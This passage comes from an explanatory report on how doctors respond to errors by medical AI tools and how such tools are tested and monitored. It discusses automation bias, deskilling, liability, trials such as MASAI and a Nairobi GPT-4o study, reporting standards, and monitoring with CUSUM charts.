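| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmap reduced the loss by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. Without heatmaps, one biased prediction cancelled the benefit of about four standard ones (11.3 divided by 2.9), so a tool like this would do net harm if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. This threshold is rough because both effects are uncertain and the survey used written cases, with no patient at risk.

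*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only 8 of its studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence, but not whether the model drew the right conclusion from that part of the image, and a doctor may not know how to interpret it.

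### Who gains and who loses

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read 324 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, and the team measured how far each answer was from the reference probability.

The AI hardly helped overall. The half of the radiologists who gained most from it came about 0.5 points closer to the reference on average, while the other half moved about 0.4 points further away. Radiologists improved by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference, but got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Errors that large were very rare, but smaller ones also did harm, and together they seem to have undone most of the benefit. Predictions that were too high did more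 damage than predictions that were too low by the same amount.

Skill, years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit. Some earlier research had suggested that weaker readers gain most, and Yu and colleagues show how this result can arise by chance. A radiologist who has an unlucky first reading of a case will usually do better on the second, whether or not the AI is any good. Weaker readers appeared to gain more when the team measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the link was no longer significant when it used separate cases.

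This seems at odds with the experiments in which inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead. But those experiments measured only how readers responded to wrong advice, and junior doctors may also gain more from correct advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) takes this view and recommends that juniors use AI only with training and supervision. In its data, however, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle collapsed lungs, so giving AI only to beginners could also leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

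With ultrasound, the doctor's technique affects the tool's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients using a live AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators. The operators' biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI result and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to judge the tool, but a doctor who takes a poor image and then trusts the result has no independent check on the image or the result.

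### Does routine use erode skill?

Doctors who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

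The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex.

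The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, but it had no comparison group of centres without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres replaced the screening patients with patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

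With the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This result is hard to explain by lost skill alone. If the software helps at all, the drop suggests either that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors searched less carefully even with AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

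*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
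|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish figure of 0.69, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in this group, although the two studies counted different growths. The estimate for the inexperienced doctors is less reliable because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

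Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the Polish study may have measured a habit of relying on the software, which fades once the software is gone, rather than a loss of ability. That would still matter for patients in hospitals that use AI only on some days or in some rooms. Budzyń and colleagues point out that it would also affect trials. If doctors search less carefully whenever the AI is off, the comparison makes the AI look better than it is. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

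The experienced Norwegian doctors may show the opposite problem. They gained nothing from AI, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some were averse to using it. Some doctors found the tool's sound signal disturbing, and its false marks can be tiring.

### Showing uncertainty, reading first, and training

Most tools give a score without indicating how reliable it is for that patient. A system presented at a radiology conference in Chicago in December 2026 puts each mammogram in one of three zones: a reliable positive, a reliable negative, or an uncertain zone where radiologists are advised to use their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three zones (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

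These are large gains, but the test was unlike screening. When unassisted readers cleared a mammogram, they were right only 66.4% of the time, so about a third of the women they cleared had cancer. In a real screening programme, almost none of the women cleared would have it. Sensitivity rose by over 30 points with no loss of specificity, which should also raise the AUC. The AUC did not rise significantly, which suggests the study was too small to be sure of the benefit. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, wants larger reader studies and tests on more varied groups of women.

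Labeling the tool's predictions as "reliable" or "uncertain" helps only if most of its mistakes fall in the uncertain group. A model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence, and a "reliable" label would then make doctors more likely to believe the error.

Another remedy is for doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI's, though the AI can still sway their final decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents read mammograms alone and then again with AI. Sometimes they changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

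If doctors read each image before seeing the AI result, a department can measure how often the AI misleads them. The thyroid review recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting how often doctors switch from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. If AI leads a department to correct 30 wrong readings but turn 25 correct ones into wrong ones, its average accuracy hardly changes, and without the first readings nobody would know that 25 patients had lost a correct diagnosis. This method takes time because the doctor has to read every image fully before the AI can save any work.

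There is little evidence that training helps doctors catch the tool's mistakes. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely, and doctors who have seen a tool fail will plausibly trust it more selectively. But the radiologists in the study by Yu and colleagues had training on the AI system and saw examples of its predictions, and its large errors still misled them. The study did not compare trained with untrained radiologists, so the training may have helped somewhat.

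### What juries make of a doctor who overrules AI

Doctors also have to consider the legal risk of wrongly rejecting the AI's advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues showed simulated malpractice cases to mock jurors. When the radiologist missed an abnormality that AI had flagged, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% did in a lung cancer case. Fewer did when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

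Many of those jurors would have blamed the radiologist anyway, so the two percentages do not measure the effect of the AI alone. Jurors also knew how each case ended, which makes a missed disease look more obvious than it was. Mock juries may not predict how courts will rule, and there are few legal precedents on AI so far. Still, the direction of the effect gives doctors a reason to go along with an alarm they believe is false. If they wrongly overrule it, the AI's output becomes evidence against them, whereas following a false alarm gives a healthy patient an unnecessary scan, which rarely leads to a lawsuit.

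In the 1,000-patient example, a doctor who is afraid to overrule the tool sends all 90 healthy people it flagged for more tests, even though filtering out false alarms is one of the main reasons to involve a doctor. Bernstein calls this "defensive medicine" and worries about the cost and anxiety it causes.

Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Telling them the rate is easy, and it corrects the assumption that the AI is always right. Related research by the same group found that double-checking the AI's results could also reduce a doctor's legal risk. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) adds that jurors may be more forgiving if the AI also missed the disease. An AI's all-clear could therefore give doctors some legal protection and less reason to check it.

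In most US states, health care providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants to change this. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and for hospitals, insurers or vendors to be responsible if they require the use of a product that causes harm. Such protection would make doctors less afraid of AI mistakes, but it could also give them less reason to look for them. The effect would depend largely on whether doctors who overruled the tool in good faith were protected as well as those who followed it.

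### Taking the human out

If doctors don't reliably catch AI's mistakes, some images might not need a doctor's check. Nash and colleagues examine this possibility for chest X-rays that AI classifies as normal. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Automatically reporting the X-rays classified as normal would give those patients an answer sooner and leave radiologists more time for the rest. The present system also fails patients whose cancer goes undiagnosed while their X-rays wait a month, even though a human will eventually read them.

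Studies report sensitivities above 99% for tools set up this way, with specificities of 28% to 67%. If half of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, a tool with 99% sensitivity and a specificity in that range would take 145 to 340 X-rays off the radiologists' list, including 5 abnormal ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 5 patients have and how many a radiologist would have missed. Nash and colleagues want any such tool to at least meet the professional standard for human reporting.

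"Normal" has no agreed definition, so one study might count healed scars or the expected results of an operation as normal and another might not. A patient can also be ill when the image looks normal. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows, but a tool that reads only the image cannot take the smoking or symptoms into account. Some studies have also found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities.

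If radiologists stopped reporting on these X-rays, hospitals could no longer find errors in the usual way, by comparing readings. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample. With 5 errors among 340 cleared X-rays, a sample of 100 would include only one or two errors, so a hospital would need to keep sampling for a long time to detect a modest decline in the tool's accuracy. Radiologists who saw only difficult and abnormal cases might also tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn it.

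UK law currently bars AI tools from issuing reports on their own, because a human operator must sign off each one. Oxipit already has a tool with European CE marking for autonomous reports of X-rays with no abnormality. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer or the hospital that installed the tool would be liable for a missed cancer. In the US, Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance while it tests AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, which Anderson sees as a sign that technology companies may begin to share liability.

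The experiments on automation bias weaken the case for having a radiologist glance at images that AI has already cleared, since a hurried look may catch little, but not the case for a radiologist who reads the image independently and knows why the patient came in. Nash and colleagues would keep that option by letting the treating doctor request a human reading, and patients would also have to be able to opt out. Many might do so, since 80% of respondents in a Royal College of Radiologists survey supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed letting it work alone.

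## What tests should a tool pass before use, and how many have passed them?

Doctors catch only some of a tool's mistakes, so developers and hospitals need to find as many as they can before patients depend on it. A test on stored images is quick and cheap but cannot show how doctors will respond to the tool. A randomised trial can, but it may take years. Researchers usually start with cheap tests and move on to more expensive ones if the tool does well.

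### From stored images to patients' health

| Test | What researchers do | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the finished tool on old cases with known outcomes | Poor ranking of patients, wrong risk estimates |
| External validation | Repeat this with patients from places that supplied no training data | Shortcuts, thresholds that suit only one hospital |
| Subgroup analysis | Split the results by type of patient, form of disease and machine | Poor results hidden by a good average |
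| Silent running | Connect the tool to a hospital's live systems but hide its results from staff | Outdated thresholds, missing inputs, scores that arrive too late |
| Prospective study | Let staff use the results, and follow new patients | Automation bias, ignored alerts, extra work |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Decide by chance who gets care with the tool, then compare patients' health | No benefit, or harm, despite accurate predictions |

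*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective test on 30,724 Norwegian breast examinations, in which the AI had an AUC of 0.93. The researchers calculated that if radiologists read only the scans the AI rated high-risk, they would have about 70% less reading to do and would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. No radiologist worked this way in the study, so the calculation assumes that radiologists would still find the cancers in those scans even though they would know the AI had rated them all high-risk.

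Silent running can reveal problems that tests on stored images don't. In London, it showed within weeks that the old thresholds for Google's system would have recalled too many women. Finding out how many cancers the system missed takes much longer.

In a prospective study, the tool's results can change what happens to patients. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a panel even if the radiologists had cleared it. Because the radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammograms, the study can identify cancers that were found only because of the AI. It cannot show whether women screened with AI live longer than women screened without it, because it had no group screened without AI.

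A randomised trial is the strongest test of a tool that guides treatment, because accuracy alone cannot show that a treatment rule helps patients. Researchers also need to repeat the subgroup analysis at every stage of testing, including the trial.

### How many patients does each group need?

A sensitivity measured on a sample is only an estimate. If p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error, the number of ill patients needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly:

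n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025, or about 196 ill patients. In a clinic where half of the patients are ill, a study would need about 392 people to include that many. In breast screening, where about 6 in 1,000 women have a cancer that screening can find, the study would need about 33,000 women.

The study would need about 33,000 women from each group it wanted to assess. If a group makes up 5% of the women screened, the programme would have to screen about 650,000 women to include enough from that group. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would require four times as many women. Comparing two groups is harder because the errors in the two estimates combine. With 196 ill patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the study could easily miss a real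 gap of 5 points.

Kelly and colleagues, who tested Google's system, gave a lower figure of 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per subgroup. One likely reason is that they counted all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, or about 17 per 1,000 women. At that rate, 196 cancers would require about 11,000 women. But a long follow-up also adds cancers that were invisible on the original mammogram, which lowers sensitivity towards 50%, where it is hardest to measure precisely. At the 54% they found, measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires about 382 cancers, or 22,000 women.

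Researchers can avoid this problem with a retrospective test, for which they collect 196 stored cancer cases from each group across many hospitals and add a sample of healthy women. The positive predictive value in such a set would be far too high, but the sensitivity would be usable. A prospective study can't select cases this way because nobody knows in advance which women have cancer.

### What the reporting standards ask for

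Researchers have written several checklists for studies of medical AI. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study should report if it develops or evaluates a prediction model, whether the model uses machine learning or older statistical methods. Its definitions require that no patient appear in both the training and the evaluation data, and that the evaluation data represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. Collins and colleagues avoid calling a model "validated" because, they argue, no model ever is.

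PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a finished study deserves trust. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it, describes 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers evaluated it. The questions cover the patients and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. A single "no" on the evaluation questions is enough to rate that part of the study at high risk of bias. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, another review, notes that the AI version added criteria on algorithmic bias and on how well the data represent patients.

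*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that studies should report when they compare an AI test's results with the true diagnosis. The list also includes what the test is for and how it fits into existing work. The other standards in the table cover studies in clinics and the datasets.

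| Standard | Applies to | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that build or evaluate a prediction model | Full reporting of data, methods and performance |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviews of such studies | Whether flaws in a study make its results misleading |
| STARD-AI | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Full reporting of the test and the comparison |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use in clinics | Safety and how staff work with the tool |
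| CONSORT-AI | Reports of clinical trials | What the AI was, how staff used it and what happened |
| STANDING Together | Health datasets and their users | Who is in the data, who is missing and which groups a tool might harm |

None of these standards sets a pass mark. A study could report all 27 TRIPOD+AI items and still find that the model misses half of all cancers. The standards make such a result easier to see if researchers follow them and journals require it. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) adds that STARD-AI's length could deter researchers, and that the checklist will need regular updates to keep up with the technology.

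### Three devices out of 1,357

Many authorised devices have little public evidence to support them. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports an analysis of 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. Public documents described a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). For almost a quarter, the company stated that it had done no such study, and for the rest the documents had no information on whether one was done.

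In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's summaries of all AI devices it had authorised by 5 December 2025 for links to registered clinical trials.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
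| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measured patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure. Only 9 trials had more than 500 participants, and 9 reported any results by subgroup. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Four turned out to be retrospective despite their registration. Radiology, the largest field, had trials for only 3 of its 1,059 devices, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiovascular medicine.

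The audit supports the claim that very few devices have an outcome trial in their FDA paperwork. The paper's title is a broader claim that the method cannot support, because a summary written when the FDA authorises a device cannot link to a trial that starts later. The count also seems to leave out MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, even though the FDA has authorised the software it tested. MASAI took place only in Sweden, and none of the 34 trials counted is listed as running in a single country outside the US.

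Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' internal studies, and that they did not compare AI with other medical devices. An outcome trial would make little sense for some products. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, may need only a good test of its measurements.

They propose three phases of testing:

- Before clearance, the company would test the device on stored data from varied patients and report their demographics.
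- Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work, with measures of safety and usability chosen in advance.
- After clearance, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring patient-centred outcomes overall and by subgroup.

The order is sensible, but the fixed sample sizes suit only some diseases. A breast screening study of 500 women would include about 3 cancers, and one of 2,000 about 12. A trial with 1,000 patients in each arm could reliably detect a fall in deaths from 30% to 24%, as might happen in intensive care. If the outcome affected only 2% of patients, the same trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the tool prevented about 70% of cases.

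### Who is in the published studies?

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies of 252 radiology products on the market. Of these studies, 392 gave some breakdown of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 gave both the number of patients in each group and the tool's performance for that group. Only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. More than half of the products had only one study.

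More recent studies were not clearly more likely to report performance by subgroup. The odds rose by about 4% a year, but the interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Studies sponsored by the product's maker were about as likely to report it as other studies. Walston and colleagues searched only up to November 2024, so their review does not cover any effect of the newest standards.

They also worked out how much an overall figure can hide. If a group makes up a share x of the ill patients and the overall sensitivity is S, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is:

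Lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) ÷ x

In studies of one widely tested chest X-ray product, sensitivity averaged 84%, and women made up an average of 47% of patients. If women made up the same share of ill patients, sensitivity in women could have been as low as 66%, which would happen if every missed case were a woman. A tool could miss everyone in a group that makes up 14% of ill patients and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that the product performs this badly, but the overall figure alone cannot rule it out.

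Publishing the breakdown would not always be enough. Walston and colleagues examined 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis tools and judged 14 too small to compare men and women. They suggest that researchers who lack demographic details for their own patients also test the tool on a shared benchmark dataset with enough people in each group. This would be cheap and could expose a gap in the training data, but not a problem caused by a local scanner.

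### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial provides stronger evidence. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

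The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not find but doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
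| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI was not much worse than the usual method, and the team decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI narrowly passed, because the upper end of that range, 1.18, was below the limit of 1.20. Radiologists also did 44% less reading in the AI group.

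Lund University announced the MASAI trial's result as "Fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in ten if AI had no effect. To have a good chance of confirming a reduction of this size, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

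The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Even if interval cancers had not fallen at all, the 76 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%, which is most of the reported gain.

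Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The rise in sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones also supports this view. In-situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. The next round of screening would give better evidence, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in that round among women previously screened with it.

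MASAI gives good evidence that a programme can use this software to save radiologists a lot of time without a large rise in interval cancers, though it did not measure deaths. The time saved matters where radiologists are scarce. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

### Primary care in Nairobi

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. As an officer filled in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked it and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks.

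The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Researchers who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the cases.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the effect because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Comparing patients within each clinic is fairer, and the estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics.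 But the overall difference was not statistically significant. The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

The team designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Under the same assumptions about clustering, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients. For rare events such as death, Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100,000. They call the tool "safe" in their abstract but caution later in the paper that the trial was too small to establish this for rare harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with AI and 17 without.

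The tool did improve the records. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics also found fewer errors with an almost identical tool. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so better notes do not prove that patients got better care. The trial found no significant change in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

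The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. Testing only the model's answers would not have shown how officers responded to them.

### Are trials too slow for software?

An AI tool can be out of date by the time its trial results are published. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of Transpara, and Larsen and colleagues have since tested version 2.1. GPT-4o was already far behind the best models when the Nairobi results came out in June 2026, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time. Abulibdeh and colleagues list this problem among the reasons companies avoid trials,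 along with cost and investors who care more about clearance than proof of benefit. If regulators required a new outcome trial for every version, developers might stop fixing known faults. Delaying a tool that works can also harm patients.

The main reply is that a trial tests a way of using the software as well as a particular version of it. MASAI tested whether one radiologist is enough for mammograms that the software gives low scores. That finding should still hold for a new version that ranks cancers at least as well, which researchers can check in days on stored mammograms. They need to check scores for individual cancers as well as the average, because the newer version of Transpara lowered the scores of some interval cancers while raising others. A hospital could then run the new version without showing doctors the results to set its threshold, and keep full trials for new uses or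 for changes that alter what doctors do. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI trials often already include updates and retesting.

A trial's length depends mostly on the outcome it measures. Interval cancers take two years to appear, but the Nairobi trial needed only 12 weeks of enrolment and two weeks of follow-up. Publication took almost another year. Software is also easy to randomise, since the clinics could switch the tool on or off for each officer's login. A health system that kept randomising logins could compare each new version with the last during ordinary care.

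An old trial remains relevant after a stronger model comes out. In the Nairobi trial, most of the advice in red alerts was already sound, but officers often didn't act on it. A newer model would give better advice, but another trial would need to test whether officers would follow it.

These replies are weakest for rare harms, because even a quick trial would need a very large number of patients to detect them. Abulibdeh and colleagues would place the outcome trial after clearance, so that patients could benefit from a tool while the evidence builds up. But once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to pay for a trial that might find no benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want insurers to tie payment to proof that patients are better off.

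## Who checks the tools once they are in use?

A trial tests one version of a tool on the scanners and patients of its time. The tool's results can get worse later if the scanner's software changes, the maker updates the tool or the hospital starts to treat different patients, so somebody has to keep checking them. Makers, hospitals and regulators each do part of this work, and the law is often unclear about who should do the rest.

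### What a hospital can track

| What the hospital tracks | When it has the data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages, scanner settings and image sharpness | Within seconds | Whether a change affects the tool's accuracy |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients the tool flags | The same day | Errors that cancel out |
| Agreement between the tool and the doctor | When the doctor signs the report | Errors that both of them make |
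| Confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results | After days, months or years | Recent changes |

Only the measures in the last row show whether the tool is right, and missed disease takes the longest to discover. A flagged patient may have a biopsy within weeks, but a cleared patient who has cancer may not return until symptoms appear. A hospital therefore learns a tool's positive predictive value long before its sensitivity. If a tool forecasts whether cancer will metastasize within ten years, the hospital has to wait that long to check the forecast.

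Outcomes can also mislead when doctors act on the tool, since even a harmful tool's AUC can rise.

### A running total that raises an alarm

All these figures vary by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for telling a real change from noise. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from normal until they are too large to ignore:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − slack)

Here x_t is the latest figure, the target is its normal value, and the slack is a small allowed deviation. S_t is the running total, which never falls below zero. The hospital chooses a limit in advance and investigates when the total passes it.

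Suppose the tool from the 1,000-patient example reads 1,000 scans a week and normally flags 18% of them. The hospital sets the slack at 1 percentage point and the limit at 5.

| Week | Share flagged | Share minus target and slack | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 17.0% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20.0% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 19.5% | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 20.5% | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 20.0% | +1.0 | 4.0 |
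| 7 | 20.5% | +1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single week is remarkable, because chance alone typically moves the share by about 1.2 points. Chance is much less likely to produce five high weeks in a row. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but would also delay real alarms. This version of the rule detects only rises, so the hospital also needs a reversed version to detect falls.

An outbreak of pneumonia could set off the alarm as easily as a fault in the tool, so someone still has to find the cause. In Scotland, a CUSUM chart would have detected the jump in Mia's recall rate within a month or so, without anyone needing to know which women had cancer. The human readers' recall rate stayed steady, which would then have suggested that the images were the cause.

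The chart would not show errors that cancel out. If the tool began to miss 20 more ill patients a week and flag 20 more healthy ones, it would still flag 18% of patients.

### When the inputs change but the AUC doesn't

A tool's performance can stay steady even when the patients it is used on change, though hospitals that track performance often assume that a steady figure means nothing has changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. From March 2020, many of the X-rays showed COVID-19, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses, but the AUC of a model for detecting 14 findings hardly changed.

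A detector that did not use the diagnoses detected the change, but with a delay. It compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers and added the model's 14 scores. A statistical test then checked whether the latest images and earlier ones could plausibly have come from the same mix of patients.

The AUC may have stayed steady because the model coped well with the new patients, or because the AUC measured the wrong thing. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it could not lower the model's score. The labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients can affect such software too. A drift alarm is a reason to retest the tool, but it does not show that the tool has harmed anyone.

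The team also simulated changes in the patient mix by adding extra patients of one kind to sets of 4,000 images. The detector detected the change when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the set, but extra patients over 65 had to make up 30%. The team could not explain this difference, but it means that this kind of monitoring may itself protect some groups better than others.

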